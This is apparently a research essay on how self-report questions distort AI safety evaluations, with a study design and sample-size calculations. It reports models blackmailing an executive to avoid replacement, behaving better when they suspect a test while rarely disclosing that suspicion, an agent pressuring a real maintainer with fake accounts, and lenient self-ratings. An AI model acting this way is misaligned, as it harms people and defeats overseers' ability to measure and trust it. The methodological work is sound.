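A safety evaluation usually has to estimate how often a model misbehaves when nobody asks it about misbehaving, and asking can badly distort that estimate. In the sycophancy test by Kocielnik and colleagues, models stopped giving in to users after a questionnaire about independent judgment. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have concluded that these models aren't sycophantic.

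### Where evaluators ask

Evaluators often ask about plans before a task begins, as Kang and colleagues did in their pledge experiment. Such a question can reveal which behavior is being tested. For example, asking "How would you handle pressure to break a policy?" signals that pressure may be coming, and the agent's answer then stays in the context as a commitment.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested suggests to it that it might be, whatever it answers. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the question will make them look safer than they are.

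Welfare researchers ask models how they feel. Anthropic's 2025 welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, for example, included interviews by Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems have interests of their own. A welfare question implies that the model's own states matter. That's probably harmless before a coding task, but it could matter a lot before a scenario where someone plans to shut the model down. The question's format may also have an effect, since Martorell and Bianchi found that asking for any single-digit rating shifted models' internal states.

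An interview after a run can't affect that run, but it can affect later ones if the software saves it to the agent's memory. A model trained on thousands of runs that end with an interview might also come to expect one and behave differently during the run because of it.

### Asking a model whether its situation is real

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails show that an executive plans to replace the model and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

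We can't tell whether Claude behaves better because it believes someone is testing it, since the researchers didn't assign that belief. Claude chose what to state, and something else may have influenced both the statement and the action. In some runs, for example, it may have examined the emails more carefully, which could have made it both more suspicious of the setup and less willing to blackmail anyone. Claude might also have been leaning towards an action already and stated whichever belief fitted it.

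The comparison also has the same gap as the pledge experiment, because every run included the instruction. If Claude had stated "real" in 40 of 100 runs and "test" in the other 60, about 26 would have ended in blackmail at the published rates. The comparison doesn't show how many would have ended that way without the instruction.

In the study's headline result, from runs without this instruction, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was 96%. Any weighted average of 55.1% and 6.5% is far below that, so the instruction may well have prevented a lot of blackmail. But other differences between the prompts could also explain the gap, so it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of asking.

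### Telling a model that it is in a test

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by telling the model that it is in a test. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' values bias their answers. They asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet in which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

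The threshold was the median of the model's ordinary estimates, so if the bet had no effect on a model, half of its estimates would lead to the good donation. The bias score is 0 for such a model and 1 for a model whose estimates always lead to the good donation. The most biased models scored about 0.8, which means about 90% of their estimates led to the good donation.

Betley and colleagues reran the test on some of the models with an opening note saying the prompt was "part of a model evaluation" and "designed to test your behavior". Bias fell in almost every model. It dropped nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro began to favour the bad cause slightly. The researchers take this as evidence that the original bias didn't come from models already assuming they were in a test, since the note would then have added no new information.

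The experiment had no neutral note of similar length, so some of the drop could come from adding any text. For example, adding Anthropic's standard system prompt for its chat app cut the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. But adding the sentence "Don't give a biased answer" did little to reduce Opus 4.7's bias, so a reminder to be careful probably doesn't explain the note's whole effect on that model.

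Asking a model whether it is being tested is also a weaker cue than telling it so. "Do you think this is a test?" leaves the answer open, and a model that answers no might then behave less carefully. Still, the result gives evaluators good reason to expect that a question hinting at a test will improve behavior in at least some models, making misbehavior look rarer than it is.

### How much a hint adds

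A hint about being tested should matter less to a model that already suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 seems to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is.

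Asking such a model about testing can add at most 4 percentage points to the share of runs in which the idea comes up. The question could still make the model more confident that it is being tested, or bring the idea to mind just before a decision. Leaving the question out wouldn't show how the model behaves without suspicion, because it almost always suspects a test anyway.

The results were very different for the older Claude Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran it through 100 simulated hacking exercises at AISI. The model raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise had been for, it said in 45% of its answers that the purpose was at least partly to test alignment.

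The question may have brought out a suspicion that Mythos 5 already had, in which case the model's behavior in the exercise may have reflected that suspicion. The question may also have led the model to think about the matter for the first time, and asking it earlier could then have changed what the model did.

A model's written reasoning does not always show whether it has recognized an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

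Researchers can use activation probes to check whether a model distinguishes tests from real-world use, without mentioning the distinction to the model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple probes could separate test prompts from real-world ones in Llama 3.3 70B. This shows that the model represents the difference, but not that the difference affects its behavior.

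Anthropic's investigators use interpretability tools to judge whether a model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made, according to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). They found strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But these findings don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which, as cheema objects, is what evaluators most need to know.

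A question such as "Is this environment simulated?" could distort a safety evaluation in either direction, because it could encourage a model to suspect that someone is judging its conduct or to decide that nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the first belief could make an evaluation underestimate misbehavior, while the second could make it overestimate misbehavior, because harming a simulated person harms nobody. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that every question about realism makes a model more careful.

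### Asking in another conversation

The simplest way to keep a question from affecting an action is to ask it in a separate session. The MASK benchmark, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), does this to test whether models lie. In one conversation, a prompt puts the model under pressure to make a false statement. In others, neutral questions establish what the model says is true without that pressure. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that answer.

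Separating the two conversations matters because a model that had just given the true answer might be less likely to contradict itself, which would make it look more honest. Betley and colleagues took the same precaution when they tested whether models could choose at random between two leisure activities. They asked about the models' preferences in a separate context, then had them pick an activity for a user who wanted a random choice. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred. Stating that preference just before choosing might have led them to correct for the bias, or to follow the preference more closely.

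Asking the model in a separate conversation works for facts and general preferences because they should be much the same in both conversations. It works less well for plans, since what an agent will do at step 40 depends on the first 39 steps, and a description of the task leaves most of those out.

### Asking in a copy of the run

A branch solves that problem by letting the evaluator ask about the agent's actual situation. Järviniemi and colleagues used one to investigate an incident from July 2026. During an AISI hacking exercise, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the exercise. It set up several fake accounts to pressure him to approve the change, and in its reasoning it described him as a simulated persona.

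The researchers went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. Like many agents on long tasks, the model was working from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence into this summary that the man was real and outside the exercise. In some copies of the run, they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, they asked it about the man and the limits of the exercise.

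With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. In the copies where it continued, it still attacked, and it did so in every run even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have badly underestimated the danger.

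The design can't show what would have happened if the question had stayed in the original run. After writing that the attack would harm a real person, Mythos 5 might have called it off. The evaluation would then have recorded the agent as safe, even though it attacked when nobody asked. Or it might have attacked anyway. The researchers could have found out simply by letting the questioned copies continue.

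Answers in a branch depend on what the question asks and when. When the researchers asked only whether the man was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models rather than six. The longer Mythos 5 worked on the task, the more likely it was to answer that he was simulated, though no evidence supported this. Asking one question at one point can therefore mislead evaluators about the whole run.

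### Forcing a choice partway through

An evaluator can also make the agent choose early instead of asking about its plans. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to navigate a grid of walls, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move it wrote out its reasoning, often in more than a thousand tokens.

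The researchers copied the model's reasoning up to some point, added a fixed ending that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probabilities of left, right, up and down. They did this at up to 80 points per decision, for 98,310 readings in all. Because each reading came from a copy, it could not affect the move the model went on to make.

The model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 by the last quarter. At the last point measured, the forced choice matched the real move every time. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a question about plans before that point would often have come while the model was still undecided.

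A forced choice has an advantage over a stated plan because it samples the behavior directly and doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. But it only shows what the model would do if it had to act now, and it is much harder to use when the action is a long series of steps rather than a choice of one of four words.

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its beliefs in separate questions, such as whether there was a wall to its left. They excluded these answers from their main measure of the gap between belief and action, because a question may bring out information that the model didn't use when it chose. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly answered that the way was blocked, which shows that the information was available to it but not that it had taken the information into account.

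One of their tests shows why the copies matter. The researchers added a sentence to the reasoning asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The preferred move always switched to the recommended one when the probability of the model's eventual move was below 0.7, and still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. The model's answer to a self-report question, unlike the question itself, might recommend an action, and it could have a similar effect if it stays in the context.

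### Asking after the action

Questions asked after a model has acted can't change the action, but the answers can still be distorted. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same piece of work in two settings. In one, the work appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other, it appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the request for a rating came as a follow-up question.

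Models were more lenient in the follow-up, especially when the work was bad and they had actually produced it themselves. When they rated their own computer code in a fresh conversation, a working solution scored higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the code in a follow-up, and to 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single reply. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code after following planted instructions to make it unsafe.

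In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 in the follow-up. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

The model's leniency toward a piece of work depended on where the work appeared in the conversation, and usually on whether the model had really written it. Telling the model that it had written the work made little difference. Anyone who checks an interview method in advance using prepared examples from another model may therefore see little of this leniency, which then appears when the agent has to judge its own conduct.

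Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript to a fresh conversation. This works well for rating an action, but it makes the model an outside reviewer. An evaluator who wants to know why the agent did something may still prefer to ask in the original context, and should expect the agent to describe its own behavior favorably.

OpenAI has tried to train models to report on themselves less generously. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-5 that is asked, after it answers, for a "confession", a report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits can lower the reward for the answer, so it has less incentive to hide its failures.

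The model often admitted to faults it had hidden in its answer, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. In tests meant to provoke misconduct, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes only cases where both happened, so it would be low for any model that seldom misbehaved, even if its confessions were dishonest.

A model could also learn to expect requests for confessions. It might then behave better, or it might misbehave more if it has learned that admitting misbehavior isn't penalized. Omitting the request from some runs wouldn't reveal this effect, because the training would have changed the model's behavior in those runs too. Researchers would need to compare models trained with and without confessions.

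### Measuring the distortion

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models. If researchers test people's attitudes, show them a film and test them again, the first test may have changed how people responded to the film. In 1949, Richard Solomon proposed a design with four groups to find out:

| Group | Tested beforehand | Sees the film | Tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
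| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of the film on people who took no earlier test, and comparing groups 2 and 4 shows the effect of the earlier test alone. If the film seems to work better in groups 1 and 2 than in groups 3 and 4, the earlier test has changed the film's effect.

An evaluator could replace the first test with a self-report question and the film with whatever the evaluation varies, such as a threat to shut the agent down. This would show whether asking about plans makes an agent less responsive to the threat.

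The MERIT guidance, a set of 14 recommendations for medical trials by French and colleagues, advises researchers to judge in advance whether reactions to measurement are likely to bias their result, to collect more data if they can't tell, and to choose a design that limits the risk. Measuring the treated and untreated groups in the same way often helps, because if a questionnaire makes everyone exercise a little more, the difference between the groups may still be accurate.

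Asking the same question in every run protects safety evaluations less than it protects experiments that compare two groups. Safety evaluators often want to know how often a model misbehaves, and if the question changes that rate, asking it every time doesn't correct the error. Even a comparison between two models is reliable only if the question affects both about equally. A question that hints at testing may have a large effect on a model like Mythos 5, which seldom mentioned testing unprompted, and little effect on a successor that mentions it constantly.

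To measure the effect of the question itself, an evaluator could use these four conditions:

| Condition | In the agent's context before it acts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unasked | The task only | The rate of misbehavior without questions |
| Asked | The task, the self-report question and the answer | The total effect of asking, when compared with unasked |
| Unrelated question | The task, a question on another topic in the same format, and the answer | The effect of the topic, when compared with asked |
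| Asked in a branch | The task only, since the question is in a discarded copy | Whether the answers predict unasked behavior |

Suppose agents skip a safety check in 10% of unasked runs, 12% of runs with an unrelated question and 15% of runs with a question about the check. Asking about the check raised the rate by 5 percentage points, about 2 of which would have come from any interruption. If agents in the branches said they would skip the check only 4% of the time, their answers underestimated the unasked rate by 6 points.

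The branch condition needs almost no extra work, because the evaluator can copy the unasked runs and ask in the copies. If the evaluator then lets those copies finish the task, they become the asked condition. The unrelated question should match the real one in length and in the kind of answer it requires. For example, a request for a number from 1 to 7 is a poor match for a request to describe a plan.

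### How many runs it takes

A rise from 10% to 15% is about what the average effect in the Wood meta-analysis of people would produce. To detect it, an evaluator first has to decide how much error to accept. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting the effect when it exists. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

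runs per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)²

The first part of the formula is about 7.85. The random variation in the two rates, shown in square brackets, is 0.2175. Dividing that by 0.0025 gives 87, and multiplying 87 by 7.85 gives about 680 runs per arm, or 1,360 in total for a simple comparison of runs where the model is asked about its plans with runs where it isn't.

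| Unasked rate | Asked rate | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 10% | 11.2% | 10,300 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |

The 11.2% row uses the smaller effect from the better-controlled studies of people, about d = 0.07. A change as large as the one in the sycophancy test would show up within a few dozen runs, but smaller changes are easy to miss. With 100 runs per arm and a starting rate of 10%, an evaluator could reliably detect only a rise to about 25% or more. Finding no significant difference in a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that the question is harmless.

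More comparisons require more runs. An evaluator who compares three conditions with the unasked runs, and tightens the threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, needs about 910 runs per arm. Using Solomon's design to test whether the question changes the effect of something else takes about 1,250 runs per group if three groups misbehave 10% of the time and the fourth 15%.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Ten runs of one scenario usually provide less information than one run each of ten scenarios, because the agent tends to do the same thing each time. Using the same scenarios in every condition and comparing results within each scenario removes much of this problem.

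Forced choices need far fewer runs when the evaluator can read the model's probabilities. One reading with the self-report question and one without might show that the probability of skipping the check rises from 0.10 to 0.15, whereas estimating each rate by sampling would take hundreds of runs. The evaluator still needs many scenarios to learn whether the effect is general.

### When the question belongs in the test

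Some evaluators could reasonably object to removing the question, because many deployed agents answer questions about themselves as part of their work. A programming agent may have to present a plan for a person to approve before it edits anything, and Khullar and colleagues describe agents that review their own code or assess whether their next action is safe. Follow-up questions in the same session are easy to add and take little extra compute, because the software can reuse computation from the conversation. If every deployed copy of an agent states its plan first, an evaluation without that step doesn't test the agent as people use it.

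In that case, an effect of asking is part of the agent's normal behavior, and may even be why the operator asks. If stating a plan makes an agent break fewer rules, its operator should want it to state one.

This argument holds for a question that deployed agents will also face, in the same words and at the same point. It doesn't cover questions that an evaluator adds. Few operators will ask a working agent whether its customers are real or how content it feels on a scale from 0 to 9, so the effects of those questions won't carry over to deployment. With an approval step, the agent also learns that a person will read its plan and may reject it. An evaluation that asks for a plan and then approves everything may not have the same effect.

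Runs without the question are useful even when the question belongs in the test, because they show how much of the agent's good conduct depends on being asked. This matters if an operator later removes the approval step to save time, or if the agent hands part of the job to a second agent that never has to state a plan.
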